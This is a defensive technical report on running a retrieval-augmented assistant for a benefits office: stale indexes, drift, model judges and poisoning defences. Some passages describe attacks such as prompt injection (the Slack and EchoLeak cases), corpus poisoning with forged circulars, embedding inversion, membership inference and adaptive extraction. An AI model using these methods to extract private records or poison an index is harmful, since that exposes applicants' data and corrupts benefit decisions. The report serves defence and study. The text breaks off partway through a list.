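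Permission checks are only as reliable as the permissions they use. Many indexes keep their own copy of each document's access list, so if the office withdraws someone's access on Monday and the index updates on Saturday, that person can still query the file until Saturday. Permissions can also be set wrongly. If a confidential file is in a folder open to all staff, they could already read it, but the assistant makes it easy to find. Permission checks also do not stop injection, since in the Slack and EchoLeak attacks the assistant used only documents that its user was allowed to read.

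The software company faces the same problem between customers. If it serves 40 cities from one shared index with a customer label on each passage, a single query that omits the label filter can return another city's case notes. Giving each city a separate index and separate access keys makes that mistake much harder, but the company must then maintain 40 indexes. Shared logs, caches of earlier answers and administrator accounts can still mix the cities' data.

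Someone may also bypass the assistant and reach the vector database, which stores the embeddings. A database open to the internet without a password exposes everything in it, usually including the passages as plain text. Network restrictions, passwords and encryption are the obvious controls, but encryption does not help once an attacker has stolen the credentials of the application that decrypts the data. A leak may oblige the office to notify the authorities. Storing only embeddings offers less protection than it seems to. An attacker who can use the same embedding model can produce millions of pairs of texts and embeddings and train a second model to reconstruct text from embeddings. The attacker can then embed each guess, compare it with the stolen embedding and correct it. This technique, called embedding inversion, tends to work better on short text, such as names and diagnoses, because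 embeddings have a fixed length and retain more of a short text. Embeddings of case notes therefore need the same protection as the notes.

With every question, the system also sends retrieved passages to a language model, often one hosted by another company. Permission checks on the index have no effect after a passage has left it. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises an experiment by the security company Dragos, which sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. Each prompt contained a unique web address and canary credentials, which are fake login details that raise an alarm when anyone uses them. Third parties opened the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos attributed this to compromised providers, unauthorised access by intermediaries that resell model capacity, and poor data handling.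 The experiment shows that such leaks happen, but the newsletter gives no leakage rate, so the likelihood for a given provider is unclear.

### Questions that reveal what the index contains

Some systems are meant to use documents without showing them, for example when a public chatbot draws on internal guidance. An outsider can try to learn from the answers whether a particular document is in the index, which is called membership inference. Sometimes a document's presence alone is sensitive, as with a letter from a women's shelter in an applicant's file.

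Xu and colleagues describe several methods for testing whether a document is in the index. In one, the attacker compares the document with the system's output. In another, the attacker asks questions that the system can answer only if it has the document. Suppose an attacker knows ten obscure details of a letter and asks about each. Nine correct answers strongly suggest that the letter is in the index, whereas two could be luck. Only an attacker who has a copy of the letter or can guess its contents well can use this method.

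Other attacks aim to copy documents the attacker has never seen. In the survey, 16 of 64 attack papers deal mainly with inferring or extracting private content. Some extraction methods make no openly suspicious requests, so a filter that looks for demands to print the source text would miss them. One of these methods uses each answer to choose the next question, following the links between documents. Permission checks stop these attacks on documents the user may not read at all. Where the system has to use a document but keep its text private, the operator can only limit how much an answer quotes and how many questions an account may ask.

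That leaves alerts on unusual access. Copying the benefits office's whole index would take at least 40,000 questions, as many as testing all of it. If 100 caseworkers share the daily 5,000 questions equally, each asks 50. An account asking 500 a day would need at least 80 days to copy the index and would stand out long before then. An account that kept to 50 would need at least 800 days. But a caseworker can look up a neighbour's file with a single question, which counting questions won't reveal. To detect that, the office would need to log which passages each user retrieved and check them against the user's assigned cases. It would also need to plant canary files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. The log would need its own access limits because it is a sensitive record of who asked about whom.

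## When does the index go stale, and what does stale content do to answers?

The benefits assistant can quote last year's income limit of €1,900 without anyone attacking it. A passage can become stale for four different reasons.

| What went wrong | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The source changed but the index did not | The new circular is in the source folder, but the next update runs on Saturday | Update the index |
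| The source itself is out of date | Nobody has saved the new circular in the folder | Obtain the new circular, then update the index |
| The index holds old and new versions | The assistant retrieves last year's circular beside this year's | Record the period in which each version applied |
| A withdrawn document survives in a copy | Someone deleted the circular, but a stored answer still gives its figure | Delete or rebuild every copy |

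### How often to update the index

Web search engines also answer from copies of documents that other people keep editing. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how many of those copies are current at a given moment. They assume that a document changes at random times, on average r times a day. The chance that a copy made t days ago still matches its source is then e^(−rt). If the system copies the document again every T days, the average of that chance over the T days is

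average share of fresh copies = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

Suppose the office has 400 rules and each changes every 100 days on average, so r = 0.01. If the office re-indexes every 30 days, 13.6% of the rules are stale at a typical moment, or about 54 of them. Re-indexing weekly reduces this to 3.4% (14 rules), and re-indexing daily reduces it to 0.5% (2 rules). When re-indexing is much more frequent than changes to a rule, the stale share is roughly rT/2, so halving the interval roughly halves the stale share.

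Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption that pages change at random by visiting about 720,000 web pages every day for four months in 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the prediction. Four months is too short to test the assumption on documents that change every 100 days.

The assumption fails for benefit rules if many of them change on the same date. Suppose 300 of the 400 rules change on 1 January, the last monthly update ran on 20 December, and the next is due on 19 January. For 18 days, three quarters of the rules are stale, just when caseworkers are asking about the new limits. Yet the average stale share over the year would be only 3.7% if the index were fully up to date the rest of the time. The office knows the date in advance, so it can schedule an extra update.

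The formula also counts every edit, even a corrected typing error. *Still Fresh?* (2026) tested whether a 2024 copy and a 2025 copy of a collection of software documents could support the answers to questions from 2023 and 2024. Only one of the facts needed had lost its support in the newer copy. An outdated copy matters more for benefit rates, since an annual adjustment changes exactly the figures that caseworkers look up.

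If the office cannot update everything often, it will keep more copies fresh by updating all files equally often than by updating them in proportion to their rate of change, as Cho and Garcia-Molina proved. Suppose one file changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and the system can refresh only one file a day. Refreshing the slower file gains an expected quarter of a day of freshness, while refreshing the faster one gains only 1/36 of a day because its copy is soon stale again. This calculation treats all files as equally important, but an income limit that caseworkers look up 40 times a day should be refreshed before a leaflet that nobody reads.

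Some publishers announce changes, so the office can update a document as soon as a notice arrives. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) extends the model to allow for notices that are missing or wrong. Each notice lowers the estimated chance that the copy is still fresh, as if more time had passed since the last update.

### What an outdated passage does to an answer

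*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 10,000 questions drawn from a set about facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia, so each question had a current and an outdated answer. The prompt gave the current date and the date each passage was last changed, and told the model to prefer the most current information. Every prompt contained the current passage and two irrelevant ones, and the table compares results with and without an outdated passage added. In the remaining answers, the model said it did not know.

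| Model | Without the outdated passage | With the outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% right, 4.3% wrong | 80.8% right, 14.6% wrong |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% right, 4.9% wrong | 68.5% right, 19.4% wrong |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% right, 4.1% wrong | 53.7% right, 19.9% wrong |

Showing the current passage beside the old one corrects most answers, but it still leaves three to five times as many wrong answers as removing the old passage does. The effect of passage order depended on the model. Llama 70B got 88.0% right with the newest passage first and 74.4% with the oldest first, while Qwen got 40.8% and 61.7%. An operator would therefore have to test the order on its own model.

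A model that knows the current answer may still abandon it when the prompt contains only an outdated document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tests this with 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as medical advice that authorities later withdrew. Of the questions each model answered correctly without retrieval, a Llama model got 30% wrong after reading one outdated document, and a Qwen model got 37% wrong. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their own knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

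Ahmed and colleagues call this a failure of "selective epistemic trust". That seems a little harsh where the prompt told the model to follow the document. A benefits office has good reason to give that instruction, since a model's training data won't include a circular issued last month. But with that instruction, the assistant will also follow an expired circular.

### Passages against memory

The model's memory can also affect which passage it follows. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of conflict: between a passage and the model's memory, between two passages, and within the memory itself, when a model gives different answers to rewordings of the same question. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) measured the first kind in tests that drew on both the passage and the remembered answer. A Llama model followed the passage 84.6% of the time for facts it knew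 poorly and 53.8% for facts it knew well.

When retrieved passages conflict, models also tend to favour the one that matches what they learned in training. This could cause errors at the benefits office every January, because a model that learned last year's limit from the ministry's website would lean towards last year's circular, even with the new one in the prompt.

### Dates that help and dates that mislead

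Ahmed and colleagues tested whether showing a model a date with each passage prevents outdated answers. They used 50 rules for which official sources clearly record when the old version stopped applying. They gave a model the same old document twice and changed only the date on which it was supposed to answer, so that the rule was in force the first time and superseded the second. The dates alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the rule had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

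A line such as "applied until 31 December 2025" is therefore much more useful than a publication date. But nobody knew the expiry date when the old circular was written, so someone has to add the line when its replacement appears.

Showing a model the date on which software collected a text can make its answers worse. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models received two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with the date of its text and its collection date. The collection date does not show which text is newer. But when the older version's collection date matched the question's date and the newer version's was one day later, five open-weight models scored 38 to 51 percentage points lower than when the two collection dates were swapped. Telling the models to ignore collection dates barely helped. The effect was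 small when the dates were months away from the question's date, but an office that re-indexes files daily would often produce dates close to it. The indexing date should therefore be logged but left out of the prompt.

The newest models did far better. Swapping the collection dates on Wikipedia pages changed the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by at most 2.3 points. At high effort, both models also answered every question correctly on 128 short invented records, each in two versions. HoH's figures therefore probably overstate the problem for such models, if the prompt includes both versions with reliable dates.

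The current version of a passage reaches the prompt only if it ranks high enough. In *FRESCO*, An, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 19 rerankers one correct passage and 50 wrong ones for each question. Of the wrong passages ranked above the correct one, 84% to 98% were obsolete. The researchers had deliberately filled the pool with obsolete passages, so the share would be lower in an ordinary index.

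Favouring recent passages helps with facts that change but can hurt on questions whose answers stay the same. One method that An and colleagues tested raised a ranking score from 62 to 78 out of 100 on the first kind of question but lowered it from 61 to 40 on the second. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their search engine. Ranking older documents lower cut the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%. A benefits office, for example, needs both this year's limits and a definition of "household" from a law that may be decades old.

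A forger can also exploit ranking by date. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added invented publication dates to passages, and all seven models tested moved the apparently newer ones up the ranking. The office should take dates from the publisher's official register, not from the text of the document.

### Keeping versions apart

The newest version is not always the right one. A caseworker who reviews a decision from last March needs the limit that applied last March, so the office can't simply delete old circulars. It can instead store a start date, an end date and a link to the next version with each passage, and add the date t that the question concerns to the retrieval rule:

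R_k(q, t) = the k passages c in C that applied on date t with the highest sim(e(q), e(c))

Unless the question indicates another date, t is today.

Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this kind of filtering in *VersionRAG*. They indexed 355 versions of five amended UK Acts and asked 547 questions. Ordinary retrieval led to a correct answer 21% to 26% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 68% to 75% for their system. Most question types were designed to depend on versions, so ordinary retrieval would do better on a caseworker's daily questions.

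A simple filter on document and version provides much of the gain. On software manuals, with GPT-5.4-mini, ordinary retrieval scored 40.5%, the filter 85.5%, and the full system 94.4%. The full system did better than the filter because it also stores a description of what changed between versions. This helps with questions such as "When did the limit rise?", which may be impossible to answer from either the old or the new circular alone.

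A filter on whole documents can still fail if a new rule leaves the old one in force for some people, such as tenants who applied before a certain date. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, handle this by giving each clause its own period and ranking candidates by

score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × time match

The time match is highest when the date in the question falls within the clause's period. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is larger when the question includes a date. The method improved a standard ranking score by up to 28.6%, but a language model wrote the test questions and documents, and the periods in real circulars may be less clear. The method only reorders what the retriever has found, so it cannot add a clause that the retriever missed.

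*NuggetIndex* (2026) stores individual facts, each with the period in which it is valid and a status such as active or contested. Of the facts it retrieved, 93.1% were valid at the time of the question, 9.1 percentage points more than with ordinary passage search. The share of answers that contradicted themselves fell by 55%, to 7.2%.

### Measuring lag and age

Index lag is the time between a change in a source and when the retriever can return the new text. The office can measure it by changing one sentence in a test document in each source every day and searching until the new sentence appears. Alerts should be based on the lag of the slowest source, because the average can look good even if one connector stopped working three weeks ago.

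A lag of zero does not help if nobody has saved the new circular in the source folder. To catch that, the office has to compare the folder with the ministry's list of circulars in force, and each document needs a named person who periodically confirms that it still applies.

The age of cited passages is a second signal, but it can be misleading because a ten-year-old law may still be in force and the ministry may already have withdrawn last month's circular. Two better measures are the share of answers about current rules that cite an expired passage, which should be close to zero, and the time since someone last confirmed each cited document. Age is still useful for spotting sudden shifts, which statistical drift tests can detect. If answers about income limits still cite year-old circulars in the second week of January, the new circulars are probably missing from the index.

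### Making deletions reach every copy

Vector databases themselves seem to delete reliably. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) deleted records from five of them in 270 trials, then repeated the searches that had ranked those records first. None of the deleted records appeared in the top 40 results.

Deleting a document can leave behind content that other software has made from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with long-term memory, found that deletion often removes the record a user can see but leaves its summaries and embeddings. Some systems only lower the record's rank, so certain queries can still retrieve it.

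Summaries that blend several documents are the hardest case. *Lightfoot* (2026) reviewed 17 open-source frameworks for graph-based retrieval. Only five let an operator delete a document, and none of those five has documentation or tests covering whether the resulting graph matches one that never contained the document. If a summary combines 30 circulars, removing one circular's contribution requires the software to rewrite the summary from the other 29.

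Deleting a document everywhere requires every derived item to carry the identifiers of its source documents. When the office deletes a letter, the software can then remove its passages from the vector and keyword indexes, clear stored answers that used it, rebuild summaries that drew on it and delete any notes based on it from the assistant's memory. Afterwards, someone should search each store for the letter's identifier and for an unusual phrase from its text, and ask the assistant a question that only the letter could answer. The question alone is a weak test, because the letter may still be in the index but rank too low to be retrieved for that wording.

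If the office restores a backup made before the deletion, the letter returns unless the software repeats every deletion made since that backup. The software therefore needs a list of those deletions. The list should contain document numbers but no names, because the applicant may have used a legal right to have their data erased.

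## Which signals show drift and falling answer quality?

The benefits assistant can get worse even if every passage in its index is current, because its questions, corpus, embeddings and language model can all drift. Each kind of drift shows up differently in the logs.

| What drifts | Example | Signal in daily use | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Caseworkers ask about a new heating grant | Lower similarity scores, more unanswered questions | Compare this month's scores and questions with an earlier month's |
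| Corpus | New case notes crowd out a circular | A few passages take up more of the retrievals | Recall on reference questions before and after each update |
| Embeddings | An upgrade changes the embedding model for questions only | Similarity scores shift on every subject at once | Embed some stored passages again and compare |
| Language model | The hosting company changes the model | Answers change although the passages do not | Rerun stored prompts |

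### New questions

Suppose the city introduces a heating grant in October and the index contains nothing about it. When residents ask about it, the retriever still returns the five closest passages, however distant they are. The best passage's similarity to the question falls, and the assistant replies more often that it cannot answer.

A fixed similarity cut-off is a poor alarm. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about postponing exams. It was meant to discard passages with a similarity below 0.3, but the lowest observed value was 0.505, so the cut-off never removed anything. Comparing similarity scores with those from an earlier period works better.

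The population stability index (PSI) does this with one number. The office sorts the scores into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (b_i − a_i) × ln(b_i / a_i)

where a_i is the share of questions in bin i in the earlier period and b_i is the share now. Suppose the best passage scored below 0.6 for 10% of questions in September, between 0.6 and 0.7 for 20%, between 0.7 and 0.8 for 40%, and higher for 30%. In October the shares are 20%, 30%, 35% and 15%. The PSI is 0.22. Banks, which use the index to check credit-scoring models, commonly treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major shift. These thresholds ignore sample size. With four bins and no real change, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.001 if each period has 5,000 questions, but 0.12 if each has only 50.

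A kernel two-sample test compares the questions themselves. A kernel k(x, y) is a measure of similarity between two items, here the embeddings of two questions. With x for September's questions and y for October's, the test calculates

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero if nothing has changed, because a September question is then about as similar to October's questions as to other September questions. To judge whether a value is too large to be chance, software pools all the questions, splits them at random into two groups a thousand times and recalculates MMD for each split. The real value is significant at the 5% level if it is higher than 95% of the random ones.

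With 5,000 questions a day, the kernel test will detect differences too small to matter. Neither test measures whether a change in the questions harms answer quality. A rush of questions about student housing shifts both numbers even if the assistant answers every one correctly. Someone has to read the October questions that are least like September's and check whether the index covers them.

### A corpus that changes its answers

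Reference questions are a fixed set with known correct passages and answers, which the office runs regularly. If each has one correct passage, then

recall at k = reference questions whose correct passage is among the k retrieved / all reference questions

Recall drops when new case notes push a circular from third place to ninth. The office can also track what share of the 25,000 places filled by its 5,000 daily questions goes to the hundred most retrieved passages. A jump in that share may point to duplicates, boilerplate or a batch of missing files.

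Average accuracy can hide large changes in individual answers. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning (2026) enlarged a web index from one part to seven while keeping the model, the prompt and 400 questions the same. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, but 40 questions got a stable new answer, meaning that both runs on each index agreed, but the answers from the two indexes differed in meaning. Gains in accuracy offset losses, and for 35 of the 40 questions, neither the old nor the new answer matched the reference, so those changes did not affect the accuracy score.

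Language models also vary from run to run, so Ning subtracts that variation:

excess churn = disagreement between old and new index − disagreement between repeated runs on the same index

This gave a difference of about 10 percentage points (21.1% minus 10.9%). Comparing one answer per index would have roughly doubled the apparent effect. A sevenfold expansion is far larger than a weekly update, and on another question set only 5 of 200 answers flipped. Some changes were improvements, such as a correct name where the system had previously replied that it did not know. The method still suits a benefits office well, because the office can run its reference questions twice on each index before releasing an update and have someone read every stable change.

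Reference questions also need upkeep. *Still Fresh?* compared its two copies of a software collection and found that relevant material had moved between repositories. A test that expects one particular file would report a failure even if the retriever had found the same text in its new location. A thousand questions reach at most 2.5% of this index, so they are much better at catching system-wide faults than a fault in one circular.

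### Questions and passages embedded by different models

Retrieval works only if the same model embeds the questions and the passages. If an update switches the questions to a new embedding model while the 200,000 passages keep their old embeddings, the distance between a new embedding and an old one means very little, because the two models arrange texts differently. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), this is true even of two versions of the same model.

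If the new embeddings have a different length, the search usually stops with an error. *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow* (2025) lists such mismatches among developers' common problems. If the lengths match, there is no error, and the retriever returns five more or less arbitrary passages. A half-finished migration is even harder to notice, because the retriever may find the newly embedded passages and miss most of the others.

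To detect a mismatch between the embedding models or versions used for passages and questions, software can re-embed a hundred stored passages each day with the current question model and compare the results with the stored embeddings. The similarity should be almost exactly 1. Some models embed questions and passages in different modes, so the test must use the passage mode. This test is more direct than tracking recall on reference questions, which should fall sharply when the mismatch affects the whole index. The software should also store the model version with each passage and block searches when versions differ.

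*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a separate index for each version of the embedding model and migrating in the background. It also suggests models whose embeddings still work when shortened, but shortening only makes the lengths match and does not align embeddings from different versions.

In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) trained a small layer that converts new questions into the old embedding space, and recovered 95% to 99% of the recall that full re-embedding would give. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) objects that reusing the old index only defers the cost of re-embedding. Deferral can be worthwhile in a large company. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports migrations that took months or quarters because engineers had to retrain other models that used the embeddings. The benefits office does not have this reason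 to defer. Its 200,000 passages, at about 100 tokens each, come to 20 million tokens. Embedding them again would cost between $0.40 and $2.60, at the prices of $0.02 to $0.13 per million tokens quoted in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*

### A language model that changes under the same name

A company that hosts a language model can alter it without renaming it. To detect this, the office can store a hundred complete prompts, including the retrieved passages, and run each one twice on the same day every week. Retrieval cannot cause a difference between weeks, because the passages stay the same. If answers differ more between weeks than between two runs on the same day, the model or its settings have probably changed.

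### Measuring quality without correct answers

Caseworkers' real questions have no answer key, so the office must rely on indirect measures. RAGAS, published in 2023, and ARES, from 2024, helped establish the now common practice of having a language model grade each answer. The grader, or model judge, checks whether the retrieved passages are relevant, whether the answer addresses the question and whether the passages support the answer (groundedness, or faithfulness).

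Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re:CAP* that these scores cannot detect what the retriever failed to find. An answer about housing aid for students can be fully grounded yet omit an exception in the next passage. Their audit, developed at JPMorgan Chase, has a language model list the topics an answer covers, query the same retriever about topics that seem to be missing, and keep documents that add something. For live questions, 73.9% of the 180 documents checked added information to the original answer.

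The audit needs 250 to 500 model calls per question, so it suits occasional samples. Its count of gaps is also a noisy warning signal, because keyword search left a difference of only 0.28 more gaps per question than a better, combined search, or 1.5 times the ordinary variation between runs.

Citation checks take fewer resources. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, give each cited sentence 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Precision is the total divided by the number of citations, and recall is the total divided by the number of sentences. An answer with one fully supported sentence, one partly supported sentence and one uncited sentence has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.5. Simple software can also check that every amount and date in an answer appears in the cited passage.

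A system can get a high groundedness score by saying little or not answering. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) found that the ranking of models reversed when the score also required them to cover the relevant facts. The office should therefore interpret groundedness alongside the share of unanswered questions.

Corrections from caseworkers are specific and take little effort to collect, but people report only the errors they notice and have time to report. Experts can find errors that caseworkers miss by reviewing a random sample of answers. They should also review the answers the judge flagged, but count them separately because they are selected for being worse than average.

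### How well model judges agree with people

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors on 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage. GPT-4o and the assessors assigned the same one of three support levels to 56% of the pairs. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of pairs, while the assessors found none in 35%. But an independent person who rechecked 537 disagreements agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor. Some assessors had overlooked a sentence in the middle of a passage, or had perhaps relied on their own knowledge.

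*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for the following year. A newer judge, GPT-OSS 120B, ranked whole systems much as the assessors did, but its scores varied more on individual questions. Judging passage relevance was harder, and agreement with people was only 0.30 to 0.34 for the best automated entries.

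Agreement varies considerably with the task. *ragR* (2026) found 90% to 93% agreement on faithfulness in three small experiments. Across 13 medical studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. One judge in that review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested judges on long passages and errors that models made naturally. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 82% of the unfaithful answers, but 40% of its flags were false alarms. It was right 75% of the time overall, about as often as a single trained annotator (77%). The researchers had picked questions that were likely to produce errors, so judges may do better on ordinary traffic. They also found that a detector trained for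 the task was 99.6% accurate on errors written on request and 73% on natural ones. An office should therefore test its judge on mistakes its own assistant has made.

Newer judges still disagree with people and with each other. GPT-5.4's average groundedness score for the exam assistant was within 0.04 points of the human average on a scale from 0 to 2, but its correctness score was 0.20 points too high. Farinas and colleagues describe its agreement with people as slight to moderate. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), judges based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 78% of answers, but their kappa was only 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If the office changes its judge, it has to rescore old answers with the new one before comparing scores over time.

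### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge that makes mistakes can still measure the rate of bad answers if the office knows how often it errs. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it leaves alone. The judge flags some answers of each kind:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains:

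true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimated share of bad answers is then 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. At that rate, 40 of every 1,000 answers are bad, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 good ones, so 60% of its flags are false alarms.

The estimate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If specificity is really 0.93, the same 8% implies a true rate of 1.4%, and if it is 0.97, the true rate is 6.5%. People have to label a sample of answers to measure specificity, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the combined uncertainty. If the judge scores 5,000 answers and people have labelled 200 good and 50 bad ones, the 95% range around the 4% estimate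 runs from about 0% to 8%.

Labelling 2,000 good answers narrows the range to between 2.3% and 5.7%. Reviewing 2,000 random answers by hand, without a judge, would narrow it to between 3.1% and 4.9%. A judge is a poor way to measure how common bad answers are when they are rare, although the office can reuse the labels next week.

A judge is more useful for detecting change. If the true rate doubles from 4% to 8%, the flagged rate rises from 8% to 11%, and an error in the assumed specificity mostly cancels out when the two flagged rates are compared. This works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Applying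 one set of error rates to both models could make the better one appear worse. The office therefore needs new labels when it replaces its language model, and probably also when its questions change a lot.

### How many answers to review

To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ by hand, reviewers need about this many answers from before the change, and as many again from after it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

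The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm in one of twenty comparisons when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the probability of detecting a real rise of this size. For a rise from 4% to 8%, n is 7.84 × 0.112 / 0.0016, or about 550 answers in each sample. At five minutes per answer, each sample takes about 46 hours. Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% would need about 6,700 answers in each sample.

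Detecting the corresponding rise in the judge's flagged rate from 8% to 11% takes about 1,500 answers per sample, which the assistant produces in less than a third of a day. The office can run the judge on all the traffic and bring in human reviewers when the flagged rate changes.

Neither approach easily finds a fault confined to one subject. If caseworkers ask about the two-person income limit 40 times a day and the assistant gets it wrong every time, the overall error rate rises by at most 0.8 percentage points. A random sample of 550 answers would include about four on this subject. The office should therefore sample by subject and review more answers on subjects where an error costs an applicant money.

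### Fully grounded and wrong

Even a perfect judge of groundedness gives the top score to an answer that repeats a forged or expired circular. The correction formula does not fix this, because it estimates how many answers lack support, and the circular supports these answers. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) notes that a system can score high on faithfulness while citing the wrong sources.

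An answer can be grounded in the retrieved passages and still be incorrect, even when none of the passages is false. Human raters gave the exam assistant a perfect 2.00 for groundedness on its ten questions about postponing exams, but only 1.37 for correctness. The assistant used a small model with 3 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have done better.

Reference questions can catch some of the errors that other signals miss, if someone takes the correct answers from the ministry's official register rather than from the index. *Orbit AI* (2026) describes an automatic check that uses expected and forbidden values. For the two-person limit, the office would expect €2,100 and forbid €1,900. The check doesn't cover subjects outside the question set, and it will reject correct answers in January unless someone updates the values.

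Several signals in the logs can help identify expired or forged passages. Index lag and validity dates reveal some expired passages, but not a forgery with a plausible date. Software can flag questions for which two retrieved passages give different limits. This would catch one forged circular retrieved beside the genuine one, but it would miss five forgeries that had pushed the genuine circular out of the results, and it would raise false alarms over notes on individual applicants. If an answer changes after an update, stays changed and can be traced to a newly added passage, it is worth checking against the register, though most such changes will reflect genuine new rules. Counting how often each passage is retrieved can reveal one that turns up for many unrelated questions, but a forgery aimed only at the income limit fills about 40 of the day's 25,000 retrieval places, too few to stand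 out.

Expert reviewers can catch any of these errors if they look up the rule in the official source. A reviewer who only opens the cited passage will make the same mistake as the judge. Caseworkers are unlikely to correct a figure that looks right and has a citation, but a rejected applicant may appeal. The office can record which answers the caseworker relied on for each decision and review them when an appeal succeeds. This signal arrives months late and misses applicants who never appeal and those who wrongly received aid.

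## Which defences stop poisoned content, and how is a poisoned index repaired?

A forged document is easiest to stop before it reaches the index, but researchers have mostly worked on later stages. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 describe attacks that begin by planting content in the corpus. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers work mainly on the corpus itself, and two of those trace an attack after it has succeeded. Advice on controlling what enters an index therefore draws more on ordinary record-keeping practice than on experiments.

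### Controls at entry

The other two papers deal with provenance, the record of where a document came from. A publisher can prove provenance with a digital signature, which it makes by computing a fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signing it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who issued the file and whether it has changed since. If the ministry signed its circulars, the benefits assistant's software could reject a forgery before indexing it. Otherwise, the software could download circulars directly from the official site and store each file's hash to detect later edits in the source folder.

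A signature proves who issued a document but doesn't show whether it is still current. An outdated circular can still have a valid signature, so its validity dates have to come from another source.

Nobody can vouch for what applicants write in their letters, and caseworkers need those letters. The software can store the type of source with each passage and search only official documents when a caseworker asks about the rules:

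R_k(q, O) = the k passages c in O with the highest sim(e(q), e(c))

If the search for an answer about income limits covers only O, the part of the index that comes from official publishers, a letter with a false income limit cannot reach that answer, however well its wording matches the question. The weak point is the step that classifies the caseworker's question. "Is this applicant below the limit?" needs two searches, one in the circulars and one in the case file, and the prompt should label the passages from the case file as the applicant's own statements.

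Few people need to edit the folder of circulars, so the office can restrict write access and have a second person approve each change. With 400 rules that each change every 100 days on average, that person would check about four changes a day. Case notes are too numerous to check this way. For web pages, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* mentions software that strips hidden instructions from the page's code. A similar step for letters could compare the text visible on the page with the text the software extracts, which would expose white type on a white background.

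### Filters between the retriever and the model

One defence is to filter out passages with high perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a passage, and machine-made gibberish scores high. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, flagged every retrieved passage with a higher perplexity than 90% of ordinary ones. On Natural Questions, this missed all the passages planted by the basic *PoisonedRAG* attack. On MS-MARCO, it missed 56% of them and flagged 8% of the genuine passages. Language models can write fluent poisoned passages, so perplexity often doesn't distinguish them from genuine ones.

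Other filters compare the retrieved passages with each other. TrustRAG groups them by embedding to find suspicious clusters, such as several near-copies of one claim, and then has a model check the remaining passages against its own knowledge. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, apply up to three checks to the top 50 passages:

1. The software embeds the passages again with a different model, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest.
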